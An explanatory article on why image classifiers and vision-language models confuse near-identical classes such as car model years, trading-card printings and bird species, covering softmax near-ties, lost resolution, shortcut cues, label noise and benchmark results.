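# Why image classifiers confuse near-identical objects, and how those confusions become costly mistakes

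## What does it mean to classify near-identical objects?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a list. An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "pickup truck" or "house sparrow". Current classifiers rarely confuse classes as different as trucks and sparrows. Fine-grained classification is the harder task of sorting images into closely related classes, such as car models or bird species. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) lists wildlife monitoring, retail and transport among the uses of fine-grained classification.

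Look-alike classes differ from each other only in small visible details. The 2011 and 2012 versions of a sedan may share every body panel and differ in one badge. Two coins may differ only in the mint mark, a tiny letter that shows which mint made them. The deciding detail is the visible feature that separates two look-alike classes.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour picture, which holds three integers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, or 1.44 million in all. All of them change when the camera moves. There is no obvious way to write a rule by hand that turns those numbers into the word "cat", so engineers collect labelled images, use a computer to fit a function to them, and test the function on images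 they kept aside.

In current classifiers, the function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the chain turns pixels into features, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that register patterns in the picture, such as a round headlight or a striped wing. The last step scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight for that class, adding up the products and adding a constant. The result is the class's raw score, called its logit. A network with 196 car classes produces 196 logits for every photograph.

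Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p_i = exp(o_i) / [exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_K)]

Here o_i is the logit of class i, p_i is its probability and K is the number of classes. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, so it labels the picture "chicken".

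Training sets the weights. For each labelled picture, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. In the textbook's example, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The computer then adjusts the weights to raise the true class's logit and lower each of the others in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gave that class.

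Softmax has a property that explains a good deal about look-alike classes: only the differences between logits count. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was, and the gap between two logits fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

o_i − o_j = log(p_i / p_j)

Suppose a classifier given a photograph of a 2011 sedan outputs logits of 6.0 for "2011 sedan", 5.8 for "2012 sedan" and 0 for "pickup" (the numbers are invented). The roof, doors and wheels raise both sedan logits far above the pickup's, but by the same amount, so they don't contribute to the 0.2 gap between the sedans. Softmax converts the three logits to probabilities of about 55%, 45% and 0.1%. If glare on the badge lowers the first logit by 0.3, the predicted label changes to "2012 sedan", while the pickup's probability stays below 1%.

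Some systems do not use a fixed row of logits once trained. *TCG-AR* (2026) describes a system that recognises trading cards in live video. There may be tens of thousands of cards, many differing only in a name, a number or an illustration, and the developers judged it impractical to retrain a classifier whenever the set changes. Their network instead converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the system finds the reference image with the closest list. It can still confuse nearly identical cards because their lists can be nearly identical too. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text, write a class name instead of picking one from a row of logits.

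### Small differences between classes, large differences within them

Wei and colleagues attribute the difficulty of fine-grained classification to small differences between classes and large variation within each class, the reverse of the usual pattern in image classification. They illustrate this with four species of tern, seabirds of similar build, shown in many different poses.

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel is not a reliable way to classify cars. A photograph of a white 2011 sedan from the front at noon differs in nearly every pixel from one of a red 2011 sedan from behind at dusk, yet both need the same label. Pictures of a 2011 and a 2012 in the same colour, taken from the same angle, need different labels but may match everywhere except in a patch around the badge. Li and colleagues show a photograph next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel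 and one tinted. Measured by pixels, all three are equally far from the original.

How much the members of a class vary depends on the kind of object. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, point out that animals of one species differ by sex and age, whereas mass-produced objects are typically identical apart from things like pose, lighting and colour. New cars and cards may well be easier to classify for this reason, but used ones also vary in condition because they pick up dents, fading and creases. The camera angle can also hide the detail that distinguishes two classes. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification*, show two SUV models that look very similar from the side but rather different from the front.

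### Counting the confusions

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gave each label to images of each true class. The one below has invented counts for 300 test photographs of two model years of the same sedan and of an unrelated pickup.

| True class | Labelled 2011 sedan | Labelled 2012 sedan | Labelled pickup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 sedan | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 2012 sedan | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
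| Pickup | 1 | 0 | 159 | 160 |

The diagonal counts the correct predictions, 267 of 300, so the accuracy is 89%. Per-class accuracy is the same calculation one row at a time: 90% for the 2011 sedan, 45% for the 2012 sedan and 99% for the pickup. The plain average of those three is 78%, lower than 89% because it counts the small class as heavily as the big ones. Of the 33 errors, 32 are between the two sedans. Someone who only wanted to tell sedans from pickups could merge the two sedan classes and report an accuracy of 99.7% from the same predictions.

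The columns show how much a user who sees only the label can trust it. The classifier assigned the label "2012 sedan" 28 times and was right 18 times, so that label is about 64% reliable on this mix of cars.

Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, write each cell as a share instead of a count:

C_pq = (images of class p with label q) / (all images of class p)

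Per-class accuracy is then C_pp, and their benchmark score is its average over all classes. Their classifier, built with methods that predate the spread of neural networks, scored 48.69% on 100 aircraft types. Accuracy ranged from 94.1% for the Eurofighter Typhoon, a fighter jet with few look-alikes in the collection, to 6.1% for the Boeing 737-300, which has several. When they counted only whether the manufacturer was right, the score rose to 71.30%.

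Those figures are out of date. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 92.2% from a small modern network on the same collection, but that network sorted the aircraft into 70 broader families, with all the 737s in one class.

### Which class, which individual, what condition

People who photograph an object and ask "what is this?" may want to know any of several things, but a class label tells them only one.

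Fine-grained classification means deciding which class an object belongs to, such as 2011 or 2012 sedans. Instance identification means deciding whether two images show the same individual object, such as the particular sedan that passed another camera ten minutes ago. Two cars of the same year, model and colour belong to the same class but are different individuals, and may differ only in a sticker, a scratch or the number plate. Researchers have separate test sets for instance identification. *BoxCars* (2017) describes one called VeRi-776, with over 50,000 images of 776 vehicles that 20 cameras recorded within one square kilometre in 24 hours. Wei and colleagues place the two tasks on one scale, with instance identification as the extreme where every class has a single member. The methods overlap, but even a perfect model-year classifier gives no evidence that two pictures show the same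 car.

An object's condition is separate from its class, so a dented 2011 sedan is still a 2011 sedan. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduces 164 yes-or-no tasks that test class and condition separately. Of these, 102 involve distinguishing two visually similar species, nine concern health ("Is the plant diseased?") and 14 concern age. A species classifier is trained with the same label for healthy and diseased plants of a species, so its training doesn't directly teach it to tell them apart. This is a problem for buyers of used goods, because price usually depends on both class and condition.

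### The standard test sets

Researchers measure progress on a handful of public image collections.

Stanford Cars contains 16,185 photographs. A typical label is "2012 Tesla Model S". Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) described the dataset as having 197 classes in *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*; the version in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 196, with 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, Krause, Deng and colleagues explain that some models look the same from year to year and that car websites have separate listings for cars that differ only in the engine. They used software to compare example pictures and merge classes that were too similar, so the closest look-alikes are not separate classes in the test.

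The collection also has no cars newer than 2012. *Car-1000* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor with 1,000 car models and 140,267 images. The best of the 16 networks trained in the paper labelled 89.45% of the test images correctly, and its accuracy averaged across classes was 87.60%.

Yang and colleagues' CompCars dataset covers 1,716 car models from 163 makes. It has 136,727 images of whole cars, 27,618 of parts such as headlights and dashboards, and 44,481 from surveillance cameras. The labels form a tree of make, model and year, but the standard classification task uses 431 models and treats all years of a model as one class. Yang and colleagues say that separating the years would be harder. They also report that most of their network's mistakes stayed within the right make. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy scores of 76.7% for the model and 82.9% for the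 make. If both scores came from the same predictions, only about a quarter of the model mistakes stayed within the right make.

FGVC-Aircraft, from Maji and colleagues, has 10,000 images of 100 aircraft variants, grouped into 70 families and 30 manufacturers. Here too, they first merged some models. The variant "Boeing 737-700" combines 87 exact models for which they found no clear evidence of a visible difference. Some of the remaining Boeing variants differ mostly in length, and counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart.

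CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird categories. According to Caltech (2011), each image comes with 15 marked body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. Caltech also warns that some of the pictures appear in ImageNet, the large general collection on which many networks are first trained, so a network may have already trained on some of the test images.

The iNaturalist datasets come from a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife sightings. The 2017 edition has 859,000 images of 5,089 species, with between nine and 3,919 training images per species, because some species are more common or photographed more often than others. Outside the laboratory, data normally has a long tail of classes with few examples each. The 2021 edition grew to 10,000 species and 2.7 million training images, with at least 152 for every species. Van Horn and colleagues acknowledge that this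 effectively removed the long tail from the training data.

### A card worth $20 or $2,000

Trading cards are a simple example of the problem. In the game Magic: The Gathering, a card's name identifies it, but one name can cover several printings. *Neural Networks Models for Analyzing Magic* (2018) explains that a small set symbol on the card represents its edition. *DraftFM* (2026) describes a model for drafting, the stage before the games when players pick cards from packs to build their decks. The software has to match card names to a database that may hold several records for one card, because of reprints or new art, and it prefers the printing from the same expansion as the packs. That is good enough for a player, since every printing of a card does the same thing in the game, but a collector pays for a specific printing.

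In an invented example, a card has two printings that are identical except for one small mark near the edge. In equally good condition, the common printing sells for $20 and the rare one for $2,000. The rare printing has a base rate of one in 200, where a class's base rate is its share of the objects the system will classify in use. The mark is the deciding detail, because everything else in the picture supports both labels equally.

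A dealer who photographs 1,000 of these cards should expect 995 common ones and five rare ones. A program that labeled every card "common" would be right 99.5% of the time. The common cards are worth $19,900 together, and the five rare ones are worth $10,000, a third of the total value.

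## Why do classifiers confuse objects that differ in one small detail?

In the trading-card example, one small mark separates a $20 card from a $2,000 one. To use the mark, a classifier needs a photograph that shows it, an input copy of that photograph with enough resolution to keep the mark visible, and weights that turn the mark into a clear difference between the two cards' logits. A classifier can lack any of these, and it often lacks more than one.

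### Lost resolution

Many image networks accept pictures of one fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger photographs first. Suppose a photograph of a sedan is 1,600 pixels wide, and the badge that identifies the model year is 40 pixels wide and 12 tall. Shrinking the photograph to a width of 224 pixels multiplies every length by 0.14. The badge then measures 5.6 by 1.68 pixels, and its area has fallen from 480 pixels to about nine.

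Many current classifiers use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the shrunken picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Later steps compare and combine these lists. The badge takes up less than 4% of one patch, and the rest is paint. The later steps therefore have very little information about the badge, even though cutting up the picture doesn't by itself erase any.

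In *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, Kriuk and Sobhy (2026) trained the same small vision transformer on five fine-grained image collections at several image sizes. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy scores.

| Collection | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 448 pixels | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (555 bird classes) | 87.69% | 90.61% | 24% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 88.25% | 90.74% | 21% |
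| CUB-200-2011 | 88.54% | 90.23% | 15% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.59% | 94.20% | 10% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.12% | 87.40% | 9% |

Accuracy rose on all five, but at least three-quarters of the errors remained, so lost resolution only partly explains them. The gain on cars may be small because Krause and colleagues had merged the most similar classes, which left few labels that depend on a badge.

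In another experiment, Kriuk and Sobhy gave the network a 224-pixel picture and replaced a quarter of its regions with sharper versions. They chose the regions either at random or by the network's attention scores, which measure how much each region contributes to the result. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher with attention than with random choice, and 4.2 points higher on the third of the NABirds photographs with the smallest birds. Both versions had the same number of pixels, so the gain came from where the sharper regions were.

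Older networks show the same effect. Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, cut the error rate on the 2017 iNaturalist collection from 29.9% to 25.4% by enlarging the input from 299 to 560 pixels. But the effect depends on the kind of picture. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) reports that doubling the picture width to 448 pixels raised accuracy on CUB birds by 15 to 18 points for three training methods, but didn't substantially help with photographs of skin lesions.

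Vision-language models usually accept larger pictures, but the services that run them also limit picture size. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes, printed in ten sizes on blank canvases, to find the smallest capitals each model could read half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide, but 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide, because the service shrinks pictures to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side. When the shrunken text was less than half of a model's readable size, no model read any code correctly. Lettering on the 2-pixel badge would be in that range. But if the same 1,600-pixel photograph went to Claude, it would arrive at full size and the badge would keep its 12 pixels.

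Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in real photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine enlarged tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. The models had not changed, so many of their earlier mistakes must have come from how the photographs were sent to them. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) had similarly found that two older open models did better on questions about small details when they also received a crop of the relevant region.

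Even when the image retains a small detail, a model may not use it. *Do You See Me*, a 2025 test of visual perception, includes squares that differ only by a slight rotation. A one-degree rotation was never detected in squares up to 28 pixels wide, twice the assumed patch width. For 14-pixel squares, accuracy stayed at zero for rotations up to three degrees and reached 67% at four.

Detail can also disappear when a network condenses all its patches into one summary. *microCLIP* (2025) maps where the attention behind such a summary falls in a photograph of a Gulfstream V, a business jet. The attention is spread over the fuselage and wing, which give the overall shape, and misses the details that separate the Gulfstream V from similar aircraft. A single picture can't show how often this happens.

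### Shortcuts in the training data

The loss that guides training depends only on the probability the network gives to the true class, so it doesn't require the network to use the small detail, such as a badge, that distinguishes two objects. If the background, paint colour or camera angle matches the label in the training photographs, using that cue lowers the loss just as well. A cue that works on the training photographs but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats the standard example of a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures and then fails to recognise cows on a beach.

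*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two terms from earlier research that help to explain which cues win. The predictivity of a cue is the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label:

predictivity = (examples where the cue matches the label) / (all examples)

Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a cue, and it is harder to define mathematically than predictivity. Imagine a training set in which 90% of the 2011 sedans stand on gravel and 90% of the 2012 sedans stand on a showroom floor. The ground has a predictivity of 0.9 and fills a third of the picture, while the badge has a predictivity of 1.0 but fills only nine pixels. A network will probably learn to use the ground first. Most training photographs then have a low loss, and because the weights change in proportion to the remaining error, there is less pressure to learn the badge.

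A network can ignore a perfectly good cue when an easier one is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex cues didn't change the trained network's score, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Real photographs aren't built like this.

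For several years the best-known shortcut was texture. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant design at the time, scan a picture with small pattern detectors. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues showed CNNs and people pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. The CNNs tended to name the surface, while people named the shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced much of the effect to how engineers alter pictures during training. Random cropping increased the bias, while blur, noise and colour distortion reduced it.

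Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the borrowed surfaces still contained pieces of outline and also covered the background, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to rely on shape. Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 28% when they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. Twenty human volunteers kept 98% of their accuracy after smoothing and 76% after shuffling. The same network trained with a newer recipe kept 62% after shuffling. CNNs fine-tuned on flower species and pet breeds also lost the most accuracy from shuffling, so the result extends to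 some fine-grained collections.

Burgert and colleagues ran the better-controlled experiment, although smoothing leaves some texture behind. The dispute over texture versus shape matters less for look-alikes, since a 2011 and a 2012 sedan have nearly the same texture and shape. For look-alikes, too, the cues a network relies on depend heavily on its training.

Background is easier to test, because software can cut out an object and paste it somewhere else. In *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, Kobs and Hotho (2022) did this with networks that retrieve the most similar pictures from a collection. They used five training methods and three test sets (Stanford Cars, CUB birds and product photographs from eBay). New backgrounds lowered the retrieval score by 13% to 16% for cars, 36% to 40% for birds and 82% to 89% for the eBay products. The figure for cars comes from the paper's results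 table, but its text gives a drop of around 20%.

Pasting probably didn't spoil the pictures in some other way, because control networks trained with random backgrounds lost almost no performance on the pasted cars. Kobs and Hotho suggest that the three collections differ because of how people take the photographs. People photograph cars in many places and birds in their habitats, while an eBay seller tends to photograph one product from several angles on the same table. A network trained on listing photographs may therefore partly learn to recognise tables, which would be little help in identifying a second-hand camera or card in someone else's house.

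More recent work finds the same dependence on background. In *CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a search with a photograph of a sandpiper returned a dunlin, a plover and a stint from similar habitat before the correct match. That is only one example, but *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on pictures with the object cut out, and every model did better than chance at naming the missing object. That test used ImageNet's broad classes, which are easier to tell apart by background than two kinds of plover would be.

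*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) used models' features to find the best match for a patch of one bird photograph in another. For some models, including the vision-language model Qwen-VL, the best match was often background or an unrelated region. Models trained to give matching pairs similar features and other pairs different features were better at finding the corresponding body part.

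Instance identification has the problem too. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) reports that some strong networks get a good deal of information from the scenery about which jaguar is in a photograph.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to model years. People park 2011 and 2012 sedans on the same streets, so background shouldn't separate them in a large, varied collection of photographs. Cars were also the least affected in Kobs and Hotho's test. A classifier is more likely to rely on shortcuts to separate look-alikes when the photographs of each class come from only one or two sources.

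### Near-ties between two logits

Even a network that has learned the deciding detail may give it little weight. Write z_a and z_b for the logits of two look-alike classes, and suppose every other class is far behind. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_a) then leaves

p_a = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_a − z_b)))

Written out with the features x_1, x_2 and so on, their weights w and each class's constant c, the gap between the logits is

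z_a − z_b = (w_a1 − w_b1)x_1 + (w_a2 − w_b2)x_2 + … + (c_a − c_b)

The features that the two sedans share have nearly equal weights and cancel out, so a weak badge feature means a narrow gap.

The first row of the table repeats the earlier example, in which glare lowered a gap of 0.2 by 0.3. The other rows apply the same change to wider gaps.

| Gap before | Probability of class a | Gap after | Probability of class a |
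|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.1 | 48% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.7 | 67% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 2.7 | 94% |
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 5.7 | 99.7% |

Only the first row changes its label. Suppose the disturbances vary from photo to photo in a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gap of 0.2 would then change sign in about 34% of photos, and a gap of 2 in about 0.003%. A car and a truck are normally much further apart than that, so the same glare doesn't change the label.

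Kriuk and Sobhy's results give some indication of how many predictions are this fragile. Two of their networks were both about 91% accurate on the 24,633 test photographs in NABirds, but on 539 photographs only one of them was right (the first on 267, the second on 272). Each network correctly classified roughly one in eight of the photographs the other got wrong. Many of these were presumably close calls, though the published counts don't include the logits needed to check this. The networks made most of their mistakes on the same photographs, and small disturbances are less likely to explain those.

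A vision-language model that reads its candidate labels as text can also confuse two objects because of the other labels on the list. In a classifier with fixed logits, removing a third class can't change which of two others scores higher. *From Glance to Focus* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested photographs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had labelled wrongly, keeping both the right label and the mistaken one on the list. Replacing or removing the other candidates corrected a substantial share of the errors, and moving the right label towards the front generally helped too. The photographs hadn't changed, so in those cases the model had received enough detail to answer correctly but hadn't used it well.

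### Too few examples and wrong labels

A network trained on only a few photographs of each class can learn to rely on coincidences. Suppose it has five training photographs of a 2011 sedan and five of a 2012, and can detect 2,000 irrelevant features, such as a tree on the left, each of which appears in half of all photographs regardless of the year. The chance that a given feature divides the ten photographs perfectly by year is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512, so about four of the 2,000 will do so by luck. On these ten photographs, those features predict the year as well as the badge does, and some are easier to detect. With ten photographs of each year, the expected number falls to 0.004.

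Real features aren't simple yes-or-no switches and often occur together, so the exact numbers mean little, but more examples do rule out more coincidences.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of why the amount of data matters. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels as briefly as possible. The description must include both the rule and the information needed to settle any labels the rule leaves uncertain. Suppose the gravel shortcut is right for 90% of the sedans. According to information theory, recording its exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per photograph. Suppose also that the badge rule has no exceptions but takes 500 more bits to describe because it is more complicated. With 200 photographs, recording the shortcut's exceptions takes 94 bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter description.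 With 2,000 photographs, it takes 938 bits, so the badge rule gives the shorter description.

The bit counts in that example are invented, but in tests on partly artificial pictures, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched from simple to complex cues in the order their theory predicts.

The long tail makes such shortages common. In the iNaturalist training data that Cui and colleagues used, around 1,500 species had fewer than 30 photographs, and accuracy on the rare species was poor. They attribute this to imbalance between classes as well as the shortage of photographs, because common classes dominate the total loss. A second round of training on a more balanced subset helped the rare species in particular, which supports the idea that imbalance itself lowers accuracy.

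Class imbalance also affects near-ties. When a photograph gives no evidence either way, the loss is lowest if the predicted probabilities match the classes' shares of the training data. For a class with 300 training photographs and a look-alike with 30, those probabilities are 91% and 9%, a logit gap of log(10), or about 2.3. The model then predicts the rarer class only if a detail such as a faint badge shifts the logit gap by more than 2.3 in that class's favor.

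Part of what Kriuk and Sobhy's networks learned was specific to their training photographs. At the 224-pixel stage, the networks' average confidence was 87–90% on those photographs and 73–79% on new ones. Training aimed for about 90% confidence instead of 100%, so the networks had nearly reached the target on the training photographs. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the gap, because it was just as large for dogs, with 100 training photographs per class, as for CUB birds, with 30.

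Wrong training labels narrow the gap between the scores a network gives to look-alikes. If 10% of the sedans in each year carry the other year's label, the network minimizes its loss by giving even a clear photograph of a 2011 sedan a 90% probability of being a 2011. That limits the gap to log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. With 30% wrong labels, the limit is 0.85. The correct year still scores higher, but a smaller disturbance can reverse the order. Mistakes that all go one way are worse, because if labellers write "2011" whenever they can't read the badge, the network learns to predict 2011 for those photographs.

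It would be easy to overstate this. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) reports that networks trained on error-prone labels from the web came close to human experts on CUB birds. The approach also scaled to more than 10,000 bird species and 14,000 species of butterflies and moths. A large supply of photographs evidently made up for many wrong labels. It is less clear that it would do so for two printings of a card, where the person who uploads the picture may not know that a second printing exists. (Wrong labels in a test set are a different problem, since they distort the score and leave the classifier as it was.)

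### When the photograph does not contain the answer

Some confusions would remain even with perfect training and unlimited resolution. If two car models differ only in the badge on the boot lid, a classifier can't tell them apart from a photograph of the front.

Suppose the deciding detail is out of view in 30% of photographs, the two classes are equally common, and nothing else in the picture distinguishes them. The best possible classifier is right on the 70% that show the detail and on half of the remainder, for a total of 85%. In general, if h is the share of photographs that hide the detail and m is the share of the more common class,

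highest possible accuracy = (1 − h) + h × m

A second photograph from another angle can raise this limit, but no change to the network can. If there are three equally common model years instead of two, a guess is right a third of the time and the limit drops to 80%.

When one class is much more common than the other, the limit on overall accuracy is higher, but that figure can obscure frequent errors on the rare class. For the two card printings, 99.5% of the cards are common ones, so a classifier can still reach 99.85% accuracy when the mark is hidden in 30% of photographs. It does this by labelling every card whose mark is hidden "common", so it correctly identifies only 70% of the $2,000 cards.

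Traffic camera images often lack the detail that distinguishes one car model from another. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) notes that many methods for recognising car models assume a suitable view of the vehicle. In surveillance pictures, the camera angle or another object may leave too little of the car visible to identify the model. Wear can also remove a deciding detail, so that even a well-taken photograph doesn't show it.

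The limit assumes that the surroundings carry no information, but sometimes they do. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) give the example of a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly covered, where the background helps identify it. They also describe how a snowfall in South Africa could mislead a classifier into taking a cheetah for a snow leopard. They argue that researchers have been too quick to treat all use of background as a fault. That seems right for wild animals, because habitat is evidence of species. But a kitchen table is no evidence of which printing of a card is lying on it, so a card classifier that beats the limit has probably found a shortcut.

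Comparing classifiers with people can help show whether a photograph contains enough information to tell similar things apart. In *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), three experts sorted photographs of the British countryside into habitat types, including several similar grasslands. All three often confused improved grassland with neutral grassland, in up to 41% of cases, and the best network also had trouble with grasslands. This suggests that the photographs lacked enough information.

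For bogs, however, two of the experts misclassified every photograph, while the third recognised 85% of them, so a skilled viewer could identify most bogs from the photographs. One expert's failure is therefore weak evidence that a photograph can't be classified. On heathland, the best expert was right 77% of the time and the network 55%.

Experts also know to look at parts of a bird picture that novices tend to overlook. *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) describes a method for finding these parts. In tests with 200 participants of varying ages and education, highlighting them helped people recognise birds they had been unable to identify.

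Ordinary knowledge helps people tell car models apart. *Democratizing Fine-grained Visual Recognition with Large Language Models* (2024) compared laypeople with systems that had no expert labels to learn from. On a collection of 196 car models, the laypeople did better than every system except the one the paper introduces. The comparison did not include classifiers trained on thousands of labelled cars.

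*Human experts vs. machines in taxa recognition* (2017) compared human experts with a neural network at identifying specimens from environmental monitoring. Experts who had the physical specimens misidentified 6.1%, while the network, working from images, misidentified 11.4%. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from the extra information they could get by examining a specimen from any side.

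## Do general vision-language models tell look-alikes apart?

A car classifier trains on labelled photographs of cars and can only answer with one of its car classes. General vision-language models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini and the open model Qwen2.5-VL, train on pictures and text about almost everything and can try to identify any object. They recognise broad classes nearly perfectly but are much worse at telling closely related ones apart.

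Most of the open models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a small network called a connector converts those features into input that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Developers usually start with an existing encoder and language model and use captioned pictures to train them to work together, a step called alignment. They then train the combined model on questions and answers about pictures. A badge or a wing stripe may not affect the answer, either because the features don't capture it or because the language model doesn't connect it with the right name.

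### Accuracy from "bird" down to species

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, by Yu, Xie and colleagues, presents FG-BMK, a test designed to separate these two reasons. The June 2026 version has 1.01 million questions and 280,000 images from 13 collections. These include CUB birds, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft, along with collections on more specialised subjects such as skin disease and aircraft seen from above.

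One part of FG-BMK asks a model questions in words. The questions are true/false ("Is the species of the bird Laysan albatross?"), multiple choice, or short answer. The other part leaves out the language model and tests the image features directly. A retrieval test checks whether pictures of the same class have the most similar features, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features, measures how well those features separate the classes.

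InternVL3, an open model with about seven billion weights, was less accurate on CUB when the multiple-choice options were more closely related. It answered correctly 99.76% of the time when the options were broad groups such as birds and insects, 90.75% when they were birds of different genera, such as an albatross and a gull, and 61.18% when they were species of one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross.

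On true/false questions, InternVL3's accuracy fell from 99.77% for broad groups to 62.48% for species. Blind guessing scores 50% on these, so the species result is poorer than it looks. If the model recognised the bird in a share k of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.6248

which makes k about 25%. The same calculation isn't possible for the multiple-choice questions, because Yu and colleagues don't state how many options each one had. The chance level would be 50% with two options and 25% with four.

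The wording of the questions mattered little. Species-level accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both formats when Yu and colleagues switched to ten differently worded templates. The model and the subject mattered much more, as these scores show (multiple choice first, then true/false):

| Model | CUB birds | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.6% / 58.8% | 58.8% / 77.6% | 68.8% / 77.5% |
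| InternVL3 | 61.2% / 62.5% | 85.5% / 86.9% | 93.1% / 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 74.0% / 71.5% | 94.8% / 89.6% | 96.7% / 94.5% |

Dogs may look easier than birds partly because of how the wrong answers were chosen. For birds, the wrong answers came from the same genus. For dogs, they presumably came from the whole range of breeds, and a poodle is easy to rule out when the picture shows a husky. A high multiple-choice score shows that a model can tell look-alikes apart only if the wrong answers resemble the right one.

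The two newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, also did worse as the categories narrowed to species, on both CUB and the 2021 iNaturalist collection. These results don't cover the stronger models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

Yu and colleagues also asked about the details that separate species, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a tail. The table gives average accuracy on CUB birds for InternVL3 and two generations of Gemini.

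| Kind of detail | InternVL3 | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Pattern | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Colour | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Overall size | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Shape | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |

The number of possible answers differs from row to row, so only the columns are directly comparable. The newer Gemini model was clearly better at colour, pattern and bill length, but no better at shape. It identified tail shape correctly 23.5% of the time. A model that misreads a bird's tail can still identify the species from other cues, but it will struggle if the tail is the deciding detail.

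### Comparison with purpose-built classifiers

General models also did worse than networks designed for a single fine-grained collection. The first column of scores below comes from general models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled pictures from these same collections, not from off-the-shelf chatbots. The next column comes from linear probes on general models' features.

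| Collection | General model, fine-tuned | Linear probe | Purpose-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 95.25% | 95.67% | 98.60% |
| Stanford Cars | 90.55% | 94.30% | 97.10% |
| Stanford Dogs | 86.49% | 90.50% | 97.30% |
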